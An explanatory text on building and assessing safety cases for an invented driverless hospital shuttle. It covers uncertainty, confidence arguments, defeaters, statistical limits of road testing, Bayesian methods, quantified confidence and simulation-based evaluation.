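If the shuttle's engineers complete the claims still marked "not yet developed" and attach evidence to each, a reader can follow the argument from the test records to the claim of fewer than one injury collision per million kilometres. The reader may still have doubts, because the engineers wrote the requirements, chose the tests and drew the conclusions without knowing everything about the street or the shuttle.

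Burton and McDermid trace such doubts to three linked uncertainties:

- **Specification uncertainty** is doubt about what the system ought to do. It covers how much risk people will tolerate, what the operational design domain contains, and what safe behaviour means in every situation that could reasonably arise there.
- **Technical uncertainty** is doubt about how the parts will perform, for example how a network will react to something unlike its training images.
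- **Assurance uncertainty** is doubt about the argument itself, and the other two feed into it.

A single omission can produce all three. If nobody thought about a person lying in the road, perhaps a patient who has collapsed outside the hospital, the engineers have no requirement for what the shuttle should do. They also have no training images of such people, so they cannot predict how the detector will react. And because they have not tested for this, the miss rate in the safety case does not cover such cases.

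### What more testing can reduce

Burton and McDermid also sort uncertainty by how well anyone can describe it. Engineers can express **statistical uncertainty** as a probability, and testing reduces it more effectively than other kinds. The shuttle's detector missed five people in 4,000 encounters, and another 40,000 encounters would give a much more precise miss rate.

**Scenario uncertainty** arises when engineers can describe a plausible situation but have no statistics about it. For example, they may not know how often porters push a patient in a bed across the road. A staged test would show how the shuttle responds, but someone would have to watch the road or ask the porters to find out how often this happens.

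**Ontological uncertainty** is ignorance that people are unaware of, often called unknown unknowns. Running more tests from the same list cannot reveal what the list is missing, and ordinary driving reveals it only by luck. If one pedestrian in 80,000 is lying in the road, a team that records 4,000 encounters has about a 5% chance of meeting one. The shuttle has to brake for someone once every ten kilometres, so the team would have to drive about 800,000 kilometres to expect a single case. A nurse who has seen patients collapse at the entrance could simply tell the team that it happens. Burton and McDermid therefore argue that resolving this kind of uncertainty takes measures from outside the system and its assurance work.

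### A separate argument for confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed a way to search a safety case for weak points. They had noticed that people writing safety cases mix arguments that a system is safe with reasons to trust those arguments. The documents grow long, because almost anything might affect safety, and readers overlook the gaps.

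They therefore put a **confidence argument** beside the safety argument. The shuttle's laser scanner belongs in the safety argument because it can stop the vehicle. A second person's check of the image labels belongs in the confidence argument because it gives a reason to trust the test results but doesn't prevent collisions.

Hawkins and colleagues treat every link in the safety argument as an assertion that someone could dispute:

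- An **asserted context** is the assertion that a list, definition or assumption is trustworthy and suits this system.
- An **asserted solution** is the assertion that a piece of evidence is trustworthy and appropriate to the claim.
- An **asserted inference** is the assertion that the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one.

The confidence argument for each link has to convince a sceptic that there are good reasons to believe the assertion, that the authors have identified its assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are tolerable. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge and does not necessarily mean that something is wrong. For example, a program that nobody has checked for endless loops may have none. But the gap shows reviewers where they might find evidence against the assertion.

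Authors can justify tolerating a deficit by showing either that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or that the rest of the argument would hold even if it did. Hawkins and colleagues use an insulin pump as an example. Its designers wrote the design document in an ordinary word processor, which might have corrupted the text. They can accept this risk because nobody has reported such errors and because tests of the finished pump would expose a serious one. Patients might also tamper with the pump. The argument again relies partly on a lack of reports, but this is weaker evidence because patients may keep quiet about tampering. It depends more on the pump's own checks, which would probably detect it.

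If a deficit is not tolerable, engineers can change the design, limit how people use the system, add an independent line of argument or collect more evidence. They could collect evidence indefinitely, so Hawkins and colleagues want the effort to reflect the risk, as judged by experts. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that two lines of argument may share the same deficit, and concede that writing a confidence argument for every link in a large safety case may be impractical. Engineers must then choose which links to examine, and may pass over the weakest because it seems too obvious to question.

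### Why machine learning leaves deeper doubts

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies this method to learned components and adds a scale, from the economist Sheila Dow, for classifying the kind of knowledge that is missing. The examples here come from the invented shuttle.

| Level | What is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | Even engineers who knew the exact miss rate could not predict how many people the detector will miss next month |
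| 2 | How strongly the data support a figure | Five misses in 4,000 encounters are compatible with a range of true miss rates |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | The 4,000 encounters may include too few wheelchair users |
| 4 | Whether anyone understands how the problem is structured | Engineers may be wrong about what makes a pedestrian hard to detect |

A second scale, from Bradley and Drechsler, ranks uncertainty by severity. Under certainty, people know everything relevant. Under mild uncertainty, they know enough to make a precise judgement, such as a well-founded probability. Under severe uncertainty, they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under ignorance they can make none.

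Burton and Herd say that an argument deserves high confidence if the uncertainty is only mild at each of the four levels. This rule is demanding because a very precise measurement at level 2 cannot make up for ignorance at level 4. Numbers also become less useful at higher levels, and at level 4 people must rely mostly on qualitative judgement.

Burton and Herd's main example is a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can only describe a pedestrian in words, so Burton and Herd see a potential for severe uncertainty, and possibly ignorance, about which characteristics matter. They suggest simplifying the task to detecting every obstacle, human or not. This would help the shuttle detect kinds of people that nobody listed, but it would also cause more needless braking.

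Engineers can also add a component that warns when an image is unlike the training data, a technique called **out-of-distribution detection**. It looks like a remedy for unknown situations, but Burton and Herd find doubts about all three kinds of assertion:

- **Context:** To define an unfamiliar image, engineers need a good definition of a familiar one, which they lack.
- **Evidence:** Unfamiliar images are rare, so there are few real cases on which to test the component. Artificial images can help.
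- **Inference:** Engineers may not know how many of the network's dangerous errors come from unfamiliar images. It might mostly miss ordinary people in ordinary scenes.

Burton and Herd conclude that engineers may be able to make a convincing argument if they understand the system well but not its surroundings, or if they cannot interpret the network but have given it a simple, well-defined task. They consider a convincing argument inconceivable with 2023 methods if the surroundings, the task and the system are all highly uncertain. A network that detects pedestrians in a city nearly fits that description. The shuttle's short route, low speed and laser scanner make its safety case easier.

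The two scales help engineers see that a precise figure may rest on a poorly understood assumption. But Burton and Herd demonstrate them on an illustrative argument and leave applying them to a range of real uses for later research. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether an uncertainty is mild or severe.

### Three deficits in the shuttle's argument

**The list of pedestrian types may be incomplete.** The engineers used this list to choose training images and tests. It includes children, wheelchair users, people on crutches and people pushing bicycles, but not people lying down. This omission is a deficit in the context.

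Suppose one pedestrian in 80,000 is lying in the road, so that the shuttle meets 1.25 such people per million kilometres. If the detector recognised none of them, its average miss rate would barely change, but the other protections would fail too. The scanner's beam is half a metre above the ground and would pass over the person. The engineers also assumed that nine in ten people missed by both systems would get out of the way, but someone who has collapsed cannot. The shuttle would then have 1.25 injury collisions per million kilometres, more than the engineers allowed for all hazards together.

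The engineers could reduce this deficit by asking porters and ambulance crews who they see on the road, studying the hospital's records of falls, and testing the shuttle with a dummy lying on the ground. They would then know about people lying down, but there may be other kinds of pedestrian nobody mentioned. New kinds may also appear later, such as users of a mobility scooter not yet on sale.

**The test labels may be wrong.** The figure of five misses in 4,000 encounters depends on the labels that mark where people were. If a labeller overlooks a person whom the detector also misses, the testers record neither an encounter nor a miss. If labellers overlooked only eight such people, about one in 500, the true count would be 13 misses in 4,008 encounters, which is above the limit of three in a thousand.

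The labeller and the detector could plausibly miss the same people, because a person in dark clothes in a shadow is hard for both to see. Burton and Herd add that labelling errors may affect some groups more than others, so the records might be wrong about which group the detector performs worst on.

A second team could label the images without seeing the first team's labels, and the engineers could compare both sets with the scanner's recordings. They could also stage encounters in which they know where everyone is standing. Artificial images reduce the risk of labelling errors, but the engineers would have to show that the images resemble the street closely enough. Even after these checks, both teams and the scanner may have missed some of the same people.

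**Good detection may not lead to safe braking.** This is a deficit in the inference from detection to braking. A detector that finds people in 95% of single images would miss 50 people in a thousand if it missed the same people in every image. The shuttle's engineers avoid this problem by counting whole encounters rather than single images.

A vehicle can recognise a person without braking for them, as the Tempe crash showed. The shuttle could recognise someone 20 metres away and still brake too late, perhaps because its software loses track of them when another person walks in between. The claims about the detector, the scanner and the brakes do not cover the software that connects them.

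The engineers could play recorded encounters through the complete software and note when it commands braking. They could also drive the whole shuttle towards moving dummies. Both tests would make the inference much stronger, but recordings and dummies do not react to the shuttle. A real pedestrian may see it slow down, take this as an invitation to cross, and step out.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

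Hawkins and colleagues accept that in most safety arguments the lower claims make the higher one probable without proving it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want the lower claims to logically entail the higher one. If the lower claims only suggest it, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that either a claim is missing or the reasoning is wrong. This requirement is part of an approach they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

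The top step of the shuttle's argument already meets this requirement, because the top claim follows by arithmetic from the shares allowed for each hazard. The doubt about unknown hazards remains, but it is now in claim 1.6, where a reader can see it and ask for evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for **indefeasible** confidence. The writers of a safety case must have considered every credible objection so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Small doubts may remain as long as the writers have identified them and can explain why they do not matter.

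A stated reason why part of the argument might be wrong is called a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by their target:

- A **rebutting** defeater gives a reason why a claim may be false, for example that the shuttle drove over a dummy lying in the road.
- An **undermining** defeater gives a reason to distrust evidence, for example that the labellers overlooked people.
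- An **undercutting** defeater identifies a flaw in an inference, for example that the shuttle may detect a person and still not brake.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how safety case authors deal with doubts about their argument. A reviewer can attach a vague doubt to the relevant part of the diagram. The authors then either dismiss it as unwarranted or turn it into a specific defeater and investigate. If they refute the defeater, the argument stands, and they can keep the exchange as a note for later readers. If the defeater is right, they have to either change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. They can accept it only if they can justify that the risk is tolerable, considering both its likelihood and its impact.

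Until the authors have done one of these things, the claim and every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim, count as unsupported, and the safety case remains open. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the detector may be good enough even if the labels are poor.

Sometimes a defeater exposes a badly worded claim. In one of the report's examples, the authors argue that a lamp is OK, and a reviewer objects that it could fail soon. The authors find that the bulb is an LED, which rules out wear but not other causes of failure. They now have to specify how long the lamp should keep working, which the original claim left out. Similarly, a reviewer could ask whether the shuttle's limit of one injury collision per million kilometres should still hold when its sensors are five years old.

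Some residual doubts concern things that the manufacturer does not control. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these contextual doubts and separates them from doubts about logic, evidence, and whether valid reasoning suits the actual use. For example, the city might move a bus stop next year, and many more people would then cross in front of the shuttle. The manufacturer cannot rule this out when it writes the safety case.

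Researchers disagree about whether assessors should see the defeaters. A colleague of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby holds that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But an assessor who sees only the polished argument cannot tell whether its authors answered an objection or never thought of it.

### A record for each doubt

Companies often document defeaters poorly, according to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*. The engineer who raised a doubt may leave, and a successor may find only a note that it has been resolved. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and turned them into a form with six questions. The shuttle's engineers might fill it in like this:

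| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | Claim 1.1.2, that the scanner stops the shuttle for 99 out of 100 people whom the detector misses |
| Why does it matter? | The scanner's beam passes over people lying in the road, and the detector may miss them too |
| Who raised it? | A hospital porter and a test engineer |
| When does it arise? | After someone falls or collapses, at any time during service |
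| Where does it apply? | To the scanner and the detector, mainly near the hospital entrance |
| How do the engineers respond? | They fit a lower scanner and repeat the tests with a dummy on the ground. A person partly under a parked van remains a risk |

The form also has fields for the version, the date and whether the doubt is still open. The engineers have to name the risk that remains after their response, which makes it harder to close a doubt with a partial solution.

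One of Gohar and colleagues' examples shows why this is useful. A drone combines radar, cameras and radio signals to detect other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, it can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The proposed remedy, which is unavailable on some drones, is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This may help with glare but not with radar clutter, which the card also lists as a cause. The card remains open and records that the drone may still miss an aircraft.

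Gohar and colleagues tested the cards on two case studies and have not yet studied how other people use them. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors select, omit or misclassify doubts to make a safety case look stronger. A company could fill in fifty cards about trivial matters and none about people lying in the road, so assessors should not treat the number of cards as a measure of quality.

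### Doubts that nobody thought of

Even honest authors can record only the doubts that occur to someone, so a long list of answered objections doesn't show that the list is complete. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby first defines indefeasibility as confidence that no new information would change the conclusion, then gives a more realistic version, in which people cannot imagine any such information. Engineers who have never imagined a person lying in the road could sincerely claim to meet the second standard.

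The difficulty is greatest for claim 1.6, on unlisted hazards, because the engineers cannot design a test for a hazard they have not thought of. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby acknowledge that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect". Their report explains how to record and assess defeaters but leaves systematic ways of finding them to later work.

Rushby replies that indefeasibility is a standard for justification, and that guaranteeing truth would require omniscience. Somebody has to decide whether the shuttle may run, and a person who has searched hard for objections has a better reason to say yes than one who has not. This is convincing only if the search was good, so the authors should also document how they searched.

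Several methods can widen the search for doubts. In Assurance 2.0, authors can write countercases that argue against their own claims. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a method that directs authors to look for ways the system may not be safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined whether language models could suggest defeaters that human analysts had not considered. A model has no career stake in the project, but gaps in its training may cause it to miss defeaters too.

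In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) also want the people who make the final decision to write down what they do not understand and whether it matters. They treat a feeling of unease as a clue to a possible defeater. They tried the method on two scenarios, one involving a fictional robotics company, but have not yet tested whether it reliably reveals how well a decision-maker understands a case.

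If two teams search separately and find mostly the same doubts, this is some evidence that few obvious ones remain. The evidence is weak if both teams are engineers with the same training, because they are likely to overlook the same things. A team that includes a porter, a wheelchair user and a bus driver would probably find more.

No search can establish claim 1.6 on paper, however. Burton and McDermid therefore want engineers to build systems that can also cope with events nobody foresaw. A lower speed, for example, makes most collisions less severe, including those with causes nobody listed.

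## How far can the remaining uncertainty be measured?

Suppose the shuttle has driven 300,000 kilometres between the station and the hospital without injuring anyone. Unlike the separate tests in the safety case, this record covers every hazard at once, including those nobody listed. Statistics can also put a limit on how much the record establishes.

### Driving without a collision

If injury collisions happen independently and at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the probability of driving *n* kilometres without one is e^(−*rn*). The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would have given the observed record a probability below 5%. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

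e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300,000 kilometres, this limit is one injury collision per 100,000 kilometres, ten times the target of one per million. The shuttle may be far safer than that, but its record is too short to show it.

The shuttle would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without an injury collision to bring the limit down to the target. Five shuttles that each cover 150 kilometres a day would take eleven years. If one collision happens, the equation becomes (1 + *rn*)e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, and the required distance rises to 4.74 million kilometres.

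The company should choose the distance in advance. If it plans to stop at 3 million kilometres after a clean record and otherwise continue to 4.74 million, a shuttle exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The test can also count against good shuttles, since even one ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of a collision within 3 million kilometres.

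The 95% confidence in such a result means that a shuttle at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this shuttle has a 95% probability of meeting the target. To work that out, an assessor would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the shuttle was to meet the target.

The safety case needs much less driving because it tests the parts separately. At one encounter every ten kilometres, the 4,000 encounters used to test the detector take only about 40,000 kilometres. The detector missed 5 people in those encounters, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of 2.6 misses in a thousand, just inside the permitted three. For the laser scanner, 9 failures in 2,000 runs give a limit of 7.9 in a thousand, inside the permitted ten. But the engineers have to rely on their assumptions about the scanner and about people getting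 out of the way, which a direct test of the whole shuttle would not need.

### Deaths and other very rare events

Deaths are rarer than injury collisions, so measuring their rate takes more driving. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, showing with 95% confidence that the vehicles' death rate is no higher takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars, because that precision requires data on nearly a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths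 and injuries before release.

The software researcher Derek Jones called Kalra and Paddock's figure of 400 years "just silly" in a mailing-list discussion in December 2025. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A company with 100,000 cars on the road already has that permission, and the public has been exposed to the risk. Strigini compared this with certifying a new type of airliner. Most large types have had low accident rates, but the regulator has to judge whether the new one is a rare exception.

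Ordinary crashes are frequent enough to make testing practical. Peter Bishop, a safety engineer, read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the cars would have to encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A low crash rate is also weak evidence of a low death rate if the system fails rarely but badly.

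Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing could not establish the reliability expected of life-critical software. Running several separately written versions side by side would not solve the problem, because testing could not show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. In the same year Bev Littlewood and Strigini considered commercial aviation's requirement that the probability of an accident be below one in a billion per hour. By the formula above, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without an accident to show this. Strigini summarises their result as showing that the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence people already had. They also considered the other evidence for such claims too weak to support them.

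### What can break the calculation

The formula depends on four assumptions, and a shuttle service could easily violate all of them.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is constant | Wear, seasons, changes in traffic | Scratched sensors make the fifth year more dangerous than the first |
| The driving is representative | Tests in easier conditions than normal service | The operator suspends trials whenever it rains |
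| The software stays the same | Updates | The record belongs to version 3.2, but the shuttle now runs version 3.3 |
| Collisions are independent | A shared cause | One patch of ice catches three shuttles on the same morning |

Even a long driving record can mislead if the driving is unrepresentative. Suppose the shuttle has four injury collisions per million kilometres in the three winter months and none in the rest of the year. If it drives the same distance every month, its average over the year is one per million. An operator that tests only from April to October could drive 3 million kilometres, or even 30 million, without an injury collision.

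Updates cause the greatest practical difficulty. An assessor who applies the formula strictly has to restart the kilometre count at zero with each new version, and no company can wait eleven years between releases. If the company asks to keep counting the kilometres driven with the earlier version because the change was small, it has to argue that the change was harmless, and the confidence then depends on that argument as well as on the driving.

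Strigini accepts that assumptions of this kind are normally wrong, but still finds the calculation useful because it gives the best result the evidence could support if every kilometre counted in full. A company that claims more than that is overconfident.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Nobody would put the shuttle on the road without already having reasons to think it safe. Bayesian inference combines those reasons with the test results. Before the test, an assessor assigns a probability to every possible collision rate. These probabilities are called the **prior**, and the assessor revises them using the test results.

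Few people can honestly state a complete prior distribution, so analysts tend to pick one that is mathematically convenient. The choice hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it strongly affects the result when there are few failures or none. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the extra assumptions hidden in the distribution then risk "dangerously unsound reasoning".

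*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends **conservative Bayesian inference** to automated vehicles. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method then uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers aimed for 0.1 injury collisions per million kilometres, a tenth of the target rate. Before the road trial, an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The assessor has no view on how far below 0.1 the rate is if they succeeded, or how far above it if they failed.

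After a record without collisions, the worst-case prior has just two points. It puts the 90% at exactly 0.1, so the shuttle is no better than the engineers' goal. The remaining 10% goes just above one per million, because a shuttle that barely misses the target is the hardest bad shuttle to expose by driving. After *n* million kilometres without an injury collision, the probability that the shuttle meets the target is at least

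0.9e^(−0.1*n*) / (0.9e^(−0.1*n*) + 0.1e^(−*n*))

After 300,000 kilometres this is 92%, so the trial has added two percentage points to the assessor's 90%. It reaches 95% after 830,000 kilometres. The distance depends strongly on the belief at the start:

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Collision-free distance for 95% confidence in the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.83 million km |
| 50% | 3.27 million km |
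| 10% | 5.71 million km |

Zhao and colleagues did the same for deaths, with a goal of a death rate a hundred times lower than human drivers'. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the cars meet that goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million is not directly comparable, because its 95% means something different. No amount of driving without a death can establish that the cars are safer than the goal, because the assessor stated no belief about death rates below it.

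If an injury collision occurs during the trial, the assessor must also state the lowest rate that anyone could achieve, given that tyres burst and brakes fail. Suppose this is 0.01 injury collisions per million kilometres. The worst-case prior then puts the 90% at that rate, because a collision would be very surprising for such a safe shuttle and so counts heavily against the possibility that the shuttle is that safe. The distance needed rises from 0.83 million to 5.4 million kilometres, more than the 4.74 million the classical test requires, so the assessor's optimism shortens the trial only if there are no collisions.

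Zhao and colleagues also considered a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had a strong belief that the old version met its goal, but has a weaker belief that the new one is no worse. For a company that updates its software every month, the small doubt about each update can therefore matter more than the length of the record.

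The method still treats each mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022) relax this assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by allowing one failure to change the probability that the next run also fails. If the shuttle's 4,000 encounters involved 800 commuters who each passed five times in the same clothes, the engineers have tested something closer to 800 independent cases than 4,000.

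The assessor needs evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking simple backup systems that contain no machine learning, and finding out how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved sound. The first would work for the shuttle's laser scanner, but driverless shuttles do not yet have a long enough history for the second. In practice, the assessor would have to base the 90% largely on the safety case, and would need a way to express confidence in a whole argument as a number.

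### Putting a number on an argument

Researchers have tried to calculate such numbers since the 1990s, mostly in one of three ways.

**Bayesian networks** connect claims and sources of doubt with arrows, and an analyst estimates how likely each one is, given those that influence it. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the labels in the detector's test are right. The claim about the miss rate is 95% likely to be true if the labels are right and 50% likely if they are wrong. The overall confidence in the claim is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 91%. A network can also show that wrong labels would undermine several claims at once.

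**Dempster-Shafer theory** separates disbelief from ignorance. An engineer who has barely looked at the labels and one who has found equally strong evidence for and against them might both give a probability of 50%. Under the theory, the first could assign 0.1 to belief and 0.1 to disbelief, leaving 0.8 uncommitted, while the second could assign 0.45 to each, leaving 0.1. Rules then combine these figures up to the top claim, though researchers disagree about which rules to use.

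In **Baconian counting**, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, engineers record how many of the known reasons for doubt they have eliminated, for example seven out of ten. The result is not a probability, and like a count of defeater cards, it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight.

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the proposers' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the output still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve, and two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce.

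One Bayesian network calculated confidence in a system's safety from the argument that its engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence that the list was complete. Lowering it from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence in safety only from about 90% to 86%, although hardly anyone who had so little confidence in the list would trust the system.

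Another example had 21 hazards and used Dempster-Shafer theory. When the evidence for one hazard strongly suggested that the engineers had not dealt with it, the score for the top claim fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other 20 hazards outweighed it. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, and the score fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed. An analyst could therefore get almost any result by choosing how finely to divide the hazards.

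In a third case, two engineers known to be hopelessly incompetent compile and check a hazard log. They work independently, and records show they attended the training. One of the techniques could assign very high confidence to their log, because its questions are about whether information on the engineers' competence exists, and here it does.

The people who proposed these methods had little evidence that their numbers were right. One group had run an experiment with 31 master's students. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 of them expected the method to make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggested better tests, such as checking whether different analysts reach similar figures and whether systems with low scores later have more accidents.

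Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the implausible results come from calculating too early. In their approach, people calculate confidence in an argument only once they have confirmed that its lower claims logically entail the higher ones and that they have dealt with every defeater. A hazard list that almost nobody trusts would fail this check, and so would the one badly controlled hazard among 21.

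They have also changed the calculation, which used to multiply the confidence in all the lower claims or add up the doubts. Both methods give very low figures for any large argument. With fifty claims at 98% each, multiplying gives 36% confidence, and adding the doubts leaves none. The new method depends on why an argument has several branches. If two kinds of test check for the same faults in different ways, together they can justify more confidence than either alone. If each branch covers a separate part of the problem, the result is the average confidence across the branches, weighted by the size of the parts. The analyst then multiplies the result by the confidence in any side claim, such as the completeness of the hazard list. In the network example, this gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and less than 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

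These figures are more sensible, and the reply deals with the published counterexamples. But it does so by having people reject weak arguments before calculating anything, so the number is no longer used to decide whether a system is acceptable, which was the use Graydon and Holloway objected to. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers only as an additional tool for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering. They support the method with worked examples, so it remains open whether claims scored at 90% are true nine times out of ten. They also acknowledge that few practitioners in published surveys and interviews are enthusiastic about such numbers.

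Even a rough figure can expose a weak spot, as a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby take from nuclear guidance shows:

overall risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

*P* is the confidence in the argument. Suppose the shuttle's safety case gives a rate of 0.6 injury collisions per million kilometres. The assessor is 95% confident in it, and would expect 20 per million if it were wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 20, or about 1.6 per million, which is above the target. Almost two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Raising the confidence to 99% would bring the risk below the target, but halving the calculated collision rate would not. However, the 20 per million is a guess, and nobody can measure that rate in advance.

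### Estimates for particular situations

An overall figure can also hide where a system is weak. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the operational design domain into situations, such as a rainy night or a foggy dawn, and keep a separate estimate for each, weighted by how often that situation occurs. They tested the method on a current object detector, YOLOv12, using driving images labelled with the weather and time of day.

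| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The many observations behind the overall 65% make it look precise, but it is far too high for fog at dawn or dusk, where the estimate is 25%. If the 22 cases behind that estimate were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, which is still well below 65%.

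When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates, they got the same overall detection rate as before, but 21 times as much uncertainty. Simple pooling had hidden how little data there was on rare situations and how uncertain their frequency was. An engineer can use the breakdown to decide whether to collect more images of fog or keep the vehicle parked until it clears.

Sorting evidence into the wrong category weakens the method. Herd and colleagues moved some results from clear days into the foggy category, as a faulty weather classifier might do. Even small amounts of this misplaced data made the detector look noticeably better in fog, because the category contained so few real fog results.

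Finer categories also need more data. If the shuttle's engineers distinguish three kinds of weather, three kinds of light and five kinds of pedestrian, they have 45 situations with an average of 89 encounters each. Even with no misses, 89 encounters only show that the miss rate is below about 3.4%, which is more than ten times the limit. The engineers therefore have to combine some situations and argue that the combined ones are alike.

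*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* describes a related method that divides the inputs of a learned classifier into small regions. It combines how often each region occurs in use with how easily small changes to an input within it cause an error. This uses more information than counting right and wrong answers, but the result still depends on knowing what the system will encounter in service.

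### What simulation can add

Testers can create rare situations in simulation as often as they like, without endangering anyone, but it is difficult to convert the results into a crash rate on real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses **importance sampling** to do this. Suppose a van pulls out dangerously in front of the shuttle once in 10,000 kilometres. The testers make it happen every ten kilometres and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. If they know the real frequency, the estimate is correct on average and takes far less driving.

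*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test site at the University of Michigan. About 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimate of one crash per 330 miles. That is roughly a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have about one crash per 330,000 miles.

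Liu and colleagues checked the simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers, which produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in real records. This match is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it looks, because they had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes to fit real crash statistics. The check also covered only human drivers interacting with each other, and people may drive differently around a driverless car.

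The larger gap is that Liu and colleagues bypassed the system's perception and told it where every vehicle and pedestrian was, so their estimate doesn't account for anything a camera or detector might miss. This hardly affects the conclusion for a system a thousand times worse than humans, but errors in perception could easily reverse it for a system estimated to be slightly better than humans.

Liu and colleagues also tested 14 driving skills in set scenarios. The system passed a skill if it avoided a collision in every sampled case, and it passed six of the 14. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, even though it had their exact positions. The researchers then calculated how confident they could be about the cases between those sampled, assuming that a system that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for braking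 distances but doubtful for a neural network, whose output can change sharply between nearly identical images.

Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software on a real track, using five cases for each of two skills, and it passed all ten. They present this as a demonstration that the method works on real vehicles. It is weak evidence about the car, because ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% even if the cases had been a random sample.

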